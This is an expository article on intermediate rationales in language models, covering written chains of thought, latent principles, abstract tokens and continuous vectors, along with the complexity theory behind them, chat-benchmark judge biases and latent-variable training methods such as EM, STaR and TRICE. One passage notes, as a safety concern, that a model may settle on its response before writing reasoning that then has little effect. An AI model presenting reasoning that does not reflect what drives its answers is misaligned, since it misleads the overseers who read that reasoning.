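# Latent Principles and Other Intermediate Rationales as Substitutes for Chain-of-Thought in Language Models

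## What an intermediate variable is and which forms it takes

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each step, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given all the tokens so far. It draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Everything the model writes therefore becomes input for what it writes later. The model also does the same amount of computation for each token. *Thinking LLMs* (2024), a paper on training models to write thoughts before they reply, points out that a model that replies at once has a fixed amount of computation for choosing its first word, however hard the request.

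Both facts make it useful for a model to produce something between the prompt and the response, called the intermediate variable, z. Its most familiar form is the chain of thought, which reasons towards the response in ordinary sentences. It can also be a one-line principle such as "be more direct", a string of invented tokens, or a series of numerical vectors that never become text. Written chains can run to thousands of tokens, and generating each one takes time and money, so researchers have been asking whether a shorter or hidden z can work as well. On a maths problem, they can check the final answer, but a letter of condolence or a piece of advice has no single correct answer, so someone has to judge it.

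### Two draws instead of one

Write x for the prompt and y for the response. A model that uses an intermediate variable first draws z from $p(z \mid x)$ and then draws y from $p(y \mid x, z)$. Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, set out these same two steps and say that written and hidden reasoning differ in the form z takes. Averaging over every z the model might have produced gives the overall probability of a response:

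$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose a model has two candidate principles for a request. It picks "be warm" with probability 0.3 and "be brief" with probability 0.7, and it writes a good reply 60% of the time after "be warm" but 20% of the time after "be brief". Overall, it writes a good reply 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Training can raise that figure by making the model pick "be warm" more often or by improving the replies it writes after picking a principle. If the intermediate variable is a vector, an integral replaces the sum.

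In real systems, the sum has too many terms to compute. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) lets z be any string of up to 128 tokens from an invented vocabulary of 64, which allows more than 10^231 strings. At run time, the model draws one z and continues from it.

Delimiters separate z from y. *Thinking LLMs* prompts the model to put its thoughts after one fixed phrase and its reply after another. A string match then finds the boundary, and the user sees only the reply. Hiding z is the developer's choice, because the text exists and an interface could show it on request.

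As the model writes each token of y, it attends to the internal activations at all earlier positions, including those in z. So z can influence y both through the tokens it contains and through what the network computed while processing them. Pause tokens are an extreme case, in which a developer inserts the same meaningless token a fixed number of times before the response. The text of z never changes, so only the activations at those positions vary with the prompt.

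### One request, four versions of z

A worried pet owner writes that her cat has eaten almost nothing since yesterday morning and is hiding under the bed. She asks whether she should be alarmed.

A written chain of thought might read: "She is frightened, so start there. A cat that stops eating can develop liver trouble within days, and hiding often means pain. Ask about vomiting, drinking and urination. Say which signs make this an emergency, and tell her to ring a vet today." This chain already contains most of the reply's content.

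A principle contains almost none of this detail. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025), in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, had small models propose principles for improving their own responses, then grouped the results into short lists. The list from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, includes "Empathy and Emotional Validation" and a longer entry about acknowledging the reader's concerns before offering advice. Either would suit a reply to the cat's owner, but neither mentions livers or vets, so the model has to supply those details as it writes. In this method, the model writes a first draft, then a principle, then a revised reply. The revised reply is therefore conditioned on both the draft and the principle, and both may contribute to any gain.

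With abstract tokens, z for the same message might be "F C AE F BB D". This made-up string imitates the 2026 work by Ramji and colleagues, which uses 64 tokens named with letters. Their embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the network, are random at the start of training. The tokens acquire any meaning they have during training, and no dictionary defines them.

Continuous thoughts also use no symbols. At each position a model computes a hidden state, which *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes as the output of the final layer, one vector of the same width as a token embedding. Normally the model turns that vector into probabilities, picks a word, and discards whatever else the vector represented, such as a second plausible next step. Coconut, the system Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues present in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024),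 instead feeds the hidden state back in as the next input without picking a word. Special markers open and close the stretch of thought, and in most of the experiments its length is fixed in advance. Ouali and colleagues produce the vectors differently, starting from random noise and refining eight vectors of 512 numbers together over 20 steps. In the example of the cat's owner, the only intermediate output that could be printed would be those 4,096 numbers.

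| Form of z | Length | Can a person read it? | What supervises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | A few sentences to thousands of tokens | Yes | Example chains, or scores for the response that follows |
| Principle | A few words to one sentence | Yes | Closeness of the revised response to a reference response |
| Abstract tokens | At most 128 tokens | The symbols are visible, their meaning is not | Written chains early in training, then scores for the response |
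| Continuous thoughts | A set number of vectors | Not without a decoder or probe | Written chains, which the vectors gradually replace or compress |

Ramji and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to reason with written chains and with abstract ones. On competition mathematics, it generated 1,671 tokens per problem with written chains and 144 with abstract ones. On everyday chat requests, it generated 496 and 225. All four counts include the response, which is a larger part of the output in chat, and this probably explains much of why the saving is so much smaller there.

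The last column of the table matters most for open-ended tasks. Coconut's training begins with ordinary written chains. At stage k, a set number of vectors replaces each of the first k written steps, and the model learns to predict the remaining text. The abstract-token method also starts from written chains, and Ouali and colleagues train a separate network to compress written chains into vectors. All three unreadable forms are therefore learned from written reasoning, so someone who wants a hidden z for letters to pet owners first needs written reasoning about pet owners. *Thinking LLMs* notes that post-training datasets typically contain human responses, or preferences between responses, with no record of the thinking. Principle discovery needs only a reference response, meaning one that the dataset marks as good, and the method in *Thinking LLMs* needs only a judge that can score responses.

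### Two meanings of "latent"

Papers on this subject use "latent" in two ways. The first comes from statistics, where a latent variable is a quantity that is missing from the data and has to be inferred. A dataset of prompts and good responses does not record which principle would have led to each response, so the principle is latent, even though it is in plain English. The title of the 2025 paper by Ramji and colleagues uses the word in this sense.

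Elsewhere, "latent" means hidden in a network's activations. The survey *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines latent space as the continuous space of internal states, where a model handles information that it has not put into tokens, and contrasts it with "explicit" or "verbal" space. Hao and colleagues observe that earlier work mostly used "latent reasoning" for hidden computation inside the transformer (the standard network design for language models), which happens whether or not the model also writes a chain of thought.

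A principle is latent only in the statistical sense, while a continuous thought is latent in both senses. Abstract tokens are absent from the original data and visible in the output, but they mean nothing to a reader. Written chains are latent if the dataset lacks them; otherwise they are ordinary training data. Whether a person can read the variable matters for oversight. A person can read a discovered principle and remove it if it is bad. Nobody can do that by looking at eight vectors, although Ouali and colleagues train a decoder that turns their vectors into a written chain for later analysis.

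### How training reaches z

Three training methods recur in this field. One is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights to make each token of a set of example texts more probable. If the examples contain a z, the model learns to write one.

In reinforcement learning with a reward model, the language model writes its own responses, a second model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ramji and colleagues use a variant for abstract tokens in which the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the update compares each score with the group's average.

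Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of outputs, one chosen and one rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities. Its common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), computes the update directly from the pairs, without using a reward model in that step. *Thinking LLMs* applies DPO to thoughts. The model writes eight outputs per prompt, each with a thought and a response, and a judge scores the responses without seeing the thoughts. The best and worst outputs, including their thoughts, form the pair, so the update also changes how the model thinks.

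### Tasks with no answer key, and how judges score them

In an alignment-oriented task, the model has to give a response that people would endorse, and no single answer is correct. The category covers open-ended help, following instructions, and refusing or complying with a request as appropriate. Most of the evidence on the first two comes from four chat benchmarks, and a strong language model judges the responses in all four.

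The smallest benchmark is MT-Bench, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. It has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, coding and mathematics. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A judge can compare two answers or grade a single answer, and published MT-Bench scores are usually averages of single-answer grades on a ten-point scale. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

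AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to each instruction (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's response. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, and 50% means parity with the baseline. If two models have win rates of 30% and 35%, each was compared with GPT-4 Turbo, but they were not compared directly with each other.

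Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard by selecting 500 harder prompts from 200,000 that users had submitted to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models. The judge rates each response against a baseline's on a five-point scale, once with each response shown first. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, selected 1,024 tasks from about a million logged conversations and gave the judge a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. Their pairwise score averages comparisons with three baselines, from +1 for "much better" to −1 for "much worse", and a separate score grades each response alone.

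These benchmarks sample different kinds of tasks. Lin and colleagues classify over 57% of Arena-Hard as coding and debugging, whereas more than half of AlpacaEval is information-seeking. A gain on Arena-Hard is therefore weaker evidence about tasks like writing letters to pet owners than one would expect from a "chat" benchmark. WildBench is more balanced, but it excludes toxic conversations, so it is of little use for measuring refusals, and safety studies need other tests.

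### What judges get wrong

Zheng and colleagues measured several biases in language models used as judges in 2023. When shown two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 reached the same verdict only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. To test for a bias toward longer answers, the researchers took 23 answers containing lists and padded each list with a reworded copy of itself. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. Some judges also appeared to favour their own answers, but there was too little data to confirm this.

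Swapping the order deals with much of the position problem. Length is more stubborn. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise and then to be as detailed as possible, and its AlpacaEval win rate against its own standard responses went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

$$\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh\big(\Delta \text{len}/\text{std}(\Delta \text{len})\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

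Here m is the tested model, b the baseline, Δlen the difference in length between their responses, and γ the difficulty of instruction x. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted regression gives the win rate the model would have had at equal length. This correction narrowed the range for GPT-4 Turbo to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is partial, since *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) still moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing how long it told the model to write.

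WildBench has a cruder fix, which turns a slight win into a tie when the winning response is much longer. Arena-Hard offers an optional correction for length and for formatting such as headers, bold text and lists. Li and colleagues report that asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without this correction, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with it. The problem persists in newer judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds that judges that handle both images and text are even more prone to verbosity bias than to position bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the bias varies by model family, so a correction tuned to one company's judge may fail on another's.

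A visible z can sway the judge, since *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists explicit reasoning steps and signs that a model has refined its own answer among the things that affect verdicts. Removing z before judging prevents this, and both *Thinking LLMs* and the 2025 principle-discovery work by Ramji and colleagues do so. But a principle like "be comprehensive" may still affect the verdict by making replies longer, as the request for more detail did. A matched control, meaning a model trained with the same data, judge and method but without z, cancels the effects of the judge's preferences that both models share from training. It does not cancel extra length caused by z, so a comparison also needs the response lengths or a score that corrects for them.

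## Theory: why producing something first can improve the response

If a model already gave every response its ideal probability, writing an intermediate variable z first would not improve its responses. The formula $p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$ holds for any probability distribution, so those probabilities would not change. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a short thought after every token of ordinary web text. When they define their objective, they concede that in principle these thoughts offer no advantage over a language model that already captures the distribution of text.

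An argument about information leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a dataset holds a reference response y* to the message about the cat that has stopped eating. At run time, the model draws z using only the prompt, its weights and some random numbers. The random numbers are independent of y*, so z gives no further evidence about y* to anyone who already knows the prompt and the weights. A chain of thought about liver problems in cats can bring out knowledge that the weights already hold, but it cannot add any. A web search could, because its results come from outside the model. During training, however, a method can show the model y* and have it look for a z that would have led to y*.

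So any gain must come from the limits of real models. A trained network's estimate of the response when it answers directly, $q(y \mid x)$, can differ from its estimate when it goes through z, $\sum_z q(z \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, z)$, and the second can be better. After Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to generate thoughts before predicting text, its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on grade-school maths problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on common-sense questions, without any training on those tasks. The thoughts helped most with tokens that were hard to predict.

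Generating z before the response might get around at least three limits. The network may be unable to do enough computation in one pass. It may never have learned the direct link from prompt to response. Or it may be able to write good responses but give too much probability to mediocre ones.

### Computation

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each token passes through all of them once. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers can compute, mostly by comparing them with circuits made of logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs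 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

Without intermediate tokens, a transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. To prove this, researchers replace each operation in a layer with a constant-depth circuit and join the circuits together. The combined circuit also has constant depth because the number of layers doesn't grow with the input. It uses majority gates to compute the averages in attention.

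In a shell game, someone hides a ball under one of five cups, rearranges the cups many times, and asks where the ball is. Following the ball one move at a time is easy, but complexity theorists believe that no constant-depth circuit can track it through arbitrarily long games. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) tested transformers on a similar task, composing a series of permutations of five items. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing a number from one to five. The chain for this task consists of the running results, so each new token requires only one small update.

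They also prove a general result, that a transformer which writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates. Each written token carries the value of one gate from the last layer back to the first, where the network has all its layers available again. Depth stops being a limit if the model writes enough tokens. The amount needed depends on the length of the input, n:

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
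|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything solvable in linear time, nothing beyond quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect these results for logarithmic precision. The last two rows assume an idealised form of attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions. In the proof for the last row, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer cannot store the tape, so it writes a log of what the machine does. To find the symbol under the machine's head, it adds up all past head movements to get the current position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

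As of August 2026, nobody had proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, so the gap between the first and last rows rests on a widely held belief. At constant precision the gap is proven, because a transformer without a chain can then no longer simulate even majority gates. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, point out that these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but do not directly imply that training will find them.

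Suppose a developer appends a thousand dots to the prompt in place of a chain of thought. The dots only make the input longer, so the first row of the table still applies as long as their number grows at most polynomially with n. Because the developer chose the dots in advance, they carry nothing from the last layer back to the first. In a network with 32 layers, the longest path of computation leading to the first word of the response is 32 layers, with or without the dots. If the model first writes a hundred tokens, that path can be 101 passes of 32 layers, or 3,232 layers.

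Filler tokens give the network more positions at which to work in parallel. That could help a real model with a task made up of many small independent checks, but it should not help with a long shell game. Each of Coconut's continuous thoughts, by contrast, returns to the first layer as input, so it adds another full pass through the network, as a word does. The computation account therefore predicts that a hidden vector could replace a written step, but that a filler token could not. Zelikman and colleagues found reasoning in language significantly more helpful than a learned pause token, which is consistent with this account, though results with pause tokens vary across experiments.

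This theory does little to explain why a five-word principle would help. The principle takes six or seven tokens however long the prompt is, so it falls below even the second row of the table. The theorems also concern a yes-or-no answer given immediately after z. A 300-token reply already involves 300 passes through the network, and seven more add about 2%. A long chain could more plausibly help, because it lets the model do a lot of computation before it commits to an opening sentence. But the theory applies only if that computation has to be serial. Calculating a drug dose from a cat's weight takes a few serial steps, but a letter of condolence has no obvious need for a long calculation.

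### Learning

A network may be deep enough to answer a question directly and still fail because the connection it needs never appeared in its training data. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names Paris, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but pages on countries rarely describe the climate of the capital. A model trained on these pages will do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris. Prystawski and colleagues use the term "locality of experience" for this pattern in the data, where things that strongly influence each other tend to appear together and more distant things do not.

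If A affects C only through B, then $P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\, P(B \mid A)$. This is the no-gain identity again, but the terms are now estimates, and some are much more accurate than others. Suppose three yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each copies its neighbour 90% of the time. C then matches A with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The training data show A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The theorem assumes a learner whose estimates are pulled somewhat towards even odds. If this lowers the estimate for neighbours from 0.90 to 0.86, going through B gives 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76. With no data on A and C together, the direct estimate is 0.50. The estimate through B is off by 0.06, and the direct estimate is off by 0.32. The theorem generalises this to chains of any length.

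To test whether transformers behave this way, Prystawski and colleagues built ten random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables and trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples from each. Each sample showed only the variables in one neighbourhood of the network. For each network, the researchers chose 25 strongly related pairs of variables and never showed both members of a pair in the same sample. The model then estimated the probability of one member given the other, either immediately or after generating values for other variables. In the second case, the researchers averaged the estimates over ten runs.

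The model made significantly smaller errors when it went through other variables first. It did about as well when it chose those variables itself as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. The benefit disappeared when it had to generate the same number of irrelevant variables. Since these gave the network just as many extra tokens to compute with, the gain, in this experiment at least, came from what z contained.

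The benefit of reasoning depended on which variables appeared together in the training samples. When samples showed nearly all the variables at once, reasoning brought little or no gain. When the researchers drew the neighbourhoods from a different network, so that variables appearing together had little to do with each other, the model learned no reliable links to chain, and its estimates stayed close to the overall frequency of each target. For pairs that had appeared together in local data, direct answers were almost perfect. Local data with reasoning also required less training. A model trained on complete data, including the pairs in question, needed over three times as much training to reach the same accuracy by answering directly.

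This explanation could apply to a principle as well as a chain of thought. Web text may contain few excellent replies to frightened pet owners, but it has plenty of advice on comforting frightened people and plenty of comforting prose. The principle "Acknowledge the worry before giving advice" might connect a frightened owner's prompt to a comforting response. However, Prystawski and colleagues leave abstract principles to future work, and every intermediate step in their experiments is a concrete value of a variable. Their averaging is also hard to apply to open-ended responses. They report high errors when they average over only a few runs, and they compare averaging over more runs to sampling several chains and taking a majority vote, which isn't possible with ten different letters to a pet owner.

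Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, regard a web page as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They had GPT-4o-mini write out the missing background and reasoning before each passage, then continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on mathematical web pages with these thoughts added. It scored 25.4% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, compared with 5.7% after training on the same pages alone.

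The thoughts do not account for that whole difference, since GPT-4o-mini is a much stronger model and some of its ability may have transferred to TinyLlama. TinyLlama scored 19.4% when it was instead trained on GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases of the pages in the style of a chain of thought. The remaining six points depend on adding thoughts to the original text. This is still evidence for the learning explanation, because it shows that text is easier to learn from when the steps that writers skip are spelled out. However, GPT-4o-mini could see the passage it was explaining, which a model answering a new prompt cannot do.

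### When worked examples save effort

The learning explanation also extends to examples in the prompt. In *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) ask how many solved examples a model needs before it can solve a new case. They treat reasoning as a Markov chain, a path through k possible states in which the odds for the next state depend only on the current one. A table of those odds, called the transition kernel, governs each of the T steps. A direct example shows only the start and end of a path, while a chain-of-thought example shows every state along it. The model in this theory counts how often each state follows another and picks the most frequent successor.

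How many examples the counter needs depends on the margin Δ, the gap in probability between the likeliest outcome and the runner-up. Leaving out constants and some terms for how evenly the paths cover the states, the requirements are:

$$n_{\text{direct}} \approx \frac{\log(k/\delta)}{\mu_{\min}\,\Delta_Q^2}, \qquad n_{\text{same}} \approx \frac{\log(k/\delta)}{T\,\pi_{\min}\,\Delta_P^2}, \qquad n_{\text{different}} \approx \frac{\log(Tk/\delta)}{q_{\min}\,\Delta^2}$$

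δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and μ, π and q with the subscript "min" are the probabilities of the rarest state in each setting. $\Delta_Q$ is the margin for the whole path, while $\Delta_P$ and Δ are margins for single steps. The T in the middle formula is important because, if every step follows the same kernel, one written-out example contains T observations of it, so the model needs roughly 1/T as many examples. This saving disappears if the steps follow different kernels, because each observation then counts towards a different table.

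One of Wang and colleagues' test rules adds 1 to a number with probability 0.8 and otherwise subtracts 2, so the margin Δ between the two outcomes is 0.6 for one step. After two steps, the most likely result is +2, with probability 0.64, and the next is −1, with probability 0.32, so the margin falls to 0.32. The number of examples needed grows with 1/Δ², so training on direct examples takes (0.6/0.32)² ≈ 3.5 times as many as training on chains. Each chain example also shows the rule twice, which raises the difference to about sevenfold. The comparison reverses for another pair of kernels they give, where the margin is 0.2 for one step and 0.28 for the whole path. In that case, training on written steps would need about twice as many examples.

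Their experiments with actual language models showed the same trend. Chains helped more when both steps used the same rule, and when the rules differed, chains did not help at all at some numbers of examples. In a more realistic test using multi-step modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like a clock), chains raised accuracy much more when every step added the same number than when the numbers differed. Similarly, for questions such as "What is the third-largest city in the second-largest state?", chains helped more if both rankings used population, or both used area, than if the question mixed the two.

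This result is rather discouraging for open-ended responses. The condition for the 1/T saving fails because going from a prompt to a principle is a different kind of step from going from a principle to a reply. A long chain of thought about a cat, for example, mixes veterinary facts, guesses about the owner's feelings and decisions about order. The theory still allows a benefit in such cases, because single steps can have larger margins than the whole path, but it doesn't guarantee one. Wang and colleagues' analysis is more encouraging for hidden variables, because it attributes the saving to the steps and not to putting them into readable words. They suggest comparing visible and hidden reasoning with equal computation at run time.

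### Commitment

Both explanations so far measure a model against the true answer or the true distribution, but matching the true distribution is not really the goal when writing a letter to a pet owner. A model that reproduced human replies perfectly would write curt and careless ones as often as people do, while a judge rewards only the good ones. So even a perfect imitator, for which the no-gain identity holds exactly, could score higher by narrowing its distribution to the better replies.

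A principle lets a model do that with almost no extra computation. In the earlier example of "be warm" and "be brief", 32% of the model's replies were good. If training makes it choose "be warm" every time, the rate rises to 60%, even though the model needs no new facts and its replies under "be warm" are no better than before. Committing to a principle is not enough by itself, since a model that keeps drawing principles at the old rates stays at 32%. The model has to choose a good principle, which then guides the whole reply.

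There is a limit to how much a principle can do this way. All the terms in the sum over z are positive or zero, so $p(y \mid x) \geq p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$, and therefore

$$\frac{p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)} \leq \frac{1}{p(z \mid x)}$$

The same bound holds for the whole set of good replies. If a model would have picked a certain principle for one request in twenty, fixing that principle can make good replies at most twenty times as likely. If it would have picked "be helpful" 90% of the time anyway, fixing it can make them at most 1.11 times as likely. A specific chain of several hundred words is so improbable in advance that the bound hardly matters. The bound assumes that the model is equally likely to give each reply whether it answers directly or samples z first. A real model can exceed it if the principle also helps in one of the other ways.

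This explanation is an interpretation that neither the expressivity theorems nor the work on locality proves. It also doesn't show why a principle is needed, since training could make good replies more likely directly, as it can in a matched control. The principle would add something only if choosing among a few short strings were easier to learn, or carried over better to new prompts, than adjusting the wording of every reply. That seems plausible, but it is a conjecture. If commitment explains the benefit, a well-chosen principle should help about as much when a person supplies it as when the model writes it, and five irrelevant words should not help.

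Of the three explanations, commitment best fits a five-word principle, though learning may also apply if the principle links things that appear separately in the training data. A long chain can benefit from all three, since the model can use it to calculate, recall intermediate facts and settle on an approach. If a chain and a principle do equally well in an experiment, the model probably didn't need extra serial computation for that task.

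### When z misleads or has no effect

If the response does not depend on the intermediate variable z, then $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the same for every z, and the sum reduces to the direct answer. Zelikman and colleagues control this dependence with a mixing head, a small added network that decides how much weight the prediction made after a thought gets relative to the prediction made without one. At zero weight, the thought has no direct effect on the next token. They needed this control because thoughts made predictions worse at first, as the pretrained model had never seen such interruptions in the middle of a text.

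Ordinary chat models have no setting that shows how much the response depends on the reasoning written before it. A model may have settled on its response before it writes any reasoning, in which case even sensible reasoning changes little. This is a concern in safety research. A true principle can also have little effect because it is redundant, as "Be clear" would be for a model that already writes clearly.

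Following a bad z is worse than having no z. In the example with two principles, a model that always picks "be brief" drops from 32% good replies to 20%. Chains of thought have more places to go wrong. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, and one error spoils the result, the chain succeeds about 60% of the time. A model that could have answered directly with 80% accuracy would therefore do worse by reasoning first.

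Wang and colleagues find that chains gain a larger relative advantage as the steps get noisier. Their noise is in the worked examples, where a counter can average it out over many cases, and the margin for the whole path shrinks faster than the margin for each step. They also cite evidence that noisy or unfaithful steps can make a model perform worse than if it answered directly. A model writing a single chain for a single request has no other cases to average over, and a mistake in its second sentence becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

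## Training objectives that learn the intermediate text from responses

Most datasets contain no z, and paying people to write one is expensive, so researchers infer it from the responses. They look for a z that makes the known response more probable, then train the model to produce a similar z from the prompt alone.

### The gradient as an average over the posterior

Let y be the reference response. The aim is to raise log p(y | x), where p(y | x) sums over every z the model might have written. Gradient ascent needs the derivative of this quantity with respect to the model's weights, for which ∇ is the usual symbol:

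$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla \log p(y \mid x) &= \frac{1}{p(y \mid x)} \sum_z \nabla\, p(z, y \mid x) \\
&= \sum_z \frac{p(z, y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log p(z, y \mid x) \\
&= \sum_z p(z \mid x, y)\, \big[\nabla \log p(z \mid x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x, z)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses the rule that the derivative of log f is the derivative of f divided by f, and the second applies the same rule in reverse. The third uses Bayes' rule to replace the ratio with the posterior, and factors the joint probability into the probability of drawing z and the probability of then drawing y.

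The expression in square brackets is what supervised fine-tuning would compute if the dataset contained z. The correct update averages this expression over the posterior on z. The posterior gives little weight to a z that would make y likely but that the model would rarely write, or to one that the model often writes but that leads to a different response.

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman et al., 2023) derives a simpler version for questions with short answers. Here z ends by stating the answer, so p(y | x, z) is either 1 or 0 and the term $\nabla \log p(y \mid x, z)$ drops out. When y is a letter of condolence, z leaves most of the wording open, so both terms matter.

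Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the classical way to use this result. In the expectation step, the algorithm holds the weights fixed and infers z for each prompt and response. In the maximisation step, it trains the model on those inferred values. The new weights imply a new posterior, so the algorithm repeats both steps. If both steps are exact, the probability of the data never falls. Ramji and colleagues use a version of this loop to discover principles.

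### A worked example

Suppose a model has three candidate principles for its reply to the cat's owner. To keep the arithmetic readable, the probabilities of the reference response are unrealistically high.

| Principle | Prior p(z \| x) | p(y \| x, z) | Product | Posterior p(z \| x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the worry first | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Be thorough | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
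| Be brief | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.44, the overall probability of the reference response. Dividing each product by 0.44 gives the posterior, which completes the expectation step.

In the maximisation step, the model's new prior is set to the posterior. The probability of the reference response rises to 0.68 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.52. A second round raises it to about 0.55, and further rounds bring it closer to 0.6, its value when the model always picks the first principle. To exceed 0.6, the model would have to make the reference response more likely under that principle, which the term $\nabla \log p(y \mid x, z)$ trains it to do.

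The posterior depends on the response y, but the new prior is conditioned only on the prompt x. A model trained on one prompt can memorise the right principle, but one trained on thousands has to learn to predict it from the prompt's features. In practice, the maximisation step only approximates the posterior.

### Inferring z by sampling

The posterior over three principles is easy to compute by hand, but there are too many possible chains of thought to list, so the early methods relied on sampling. In the simplest procedure, rejection sampling, the model writes a rationale from the prompt, and the trainer keeps it if it ends in the right answer. The kept rationales are true samples from the posterior, but if the model gets a question right only once in a hundred tries, each kept rationale takes about a hundred tries.

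A team led by Eric Zelikman introduced STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, in 2022 with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The model wrote one rationale per question. If its answer was wrong, it tried again with the correct answer as a hint. The team fine-tuned the model on the rationales that reached the right answer and repeated the cycle.

Phan and colleagues found two weaknesses in STaR when they retested it. STaR always takes the most probable next token, so once the model has memorised a set of rationales, it writes the same ones in the next cycle. STaR also gives hard questions too little weight. It approximately follows the gradient of p(y | x), which is the gradient of log p(y | x) multiplied by p(y | x). That multiplier is one-fiftieth as large for a question the model answers correctly 1% of the time as for one it answers correctly half the time.

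Phan and colleagues proposed TRICE, which uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a difficult distribution by repeatedly proposing replacements for a current sample. TRICE stores one rationale per question, at first usually one that the model wrote with the answer in view. In each round the model proposes a new rationale $\tilde{z}$ from the prompt alone, and the proposal replaces the stored z with probability

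$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y \mid x, \tilde{z})}{p(y \mid x, z)}\right\}$$

If the stored principle for the cat's owner is "Acknowledge the worry first" and the model proposes "Be thorough", the proposal replaces it with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. "Be brief" would replace it with probability one sixth. Over many rounds, the three principles are stored with frequencies 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05, respectively. When answers are either right or wrong, a proposed rationale replaces the stored one exactly when it is correct.

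The full version also learns from failures. When a proposal is wrong, the update raises the probability of the stored rationale and lowers that of the failed one. The decrease is larger when the model is more accurate, because mistakes are more informative when they are rare.

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a mid-sized Google model, using grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and the 27 varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. They trained only a set of vectors placed before the prompt.

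| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no rationale | 19.4% | 70.4% |
| STaR | 53.5% | 62.0% |
| Human-written rationales | 58.6% | not tested |
| Rejection sampling | 77.9% | 64.6% |
| TRICE | 74.7% | 72.8% |

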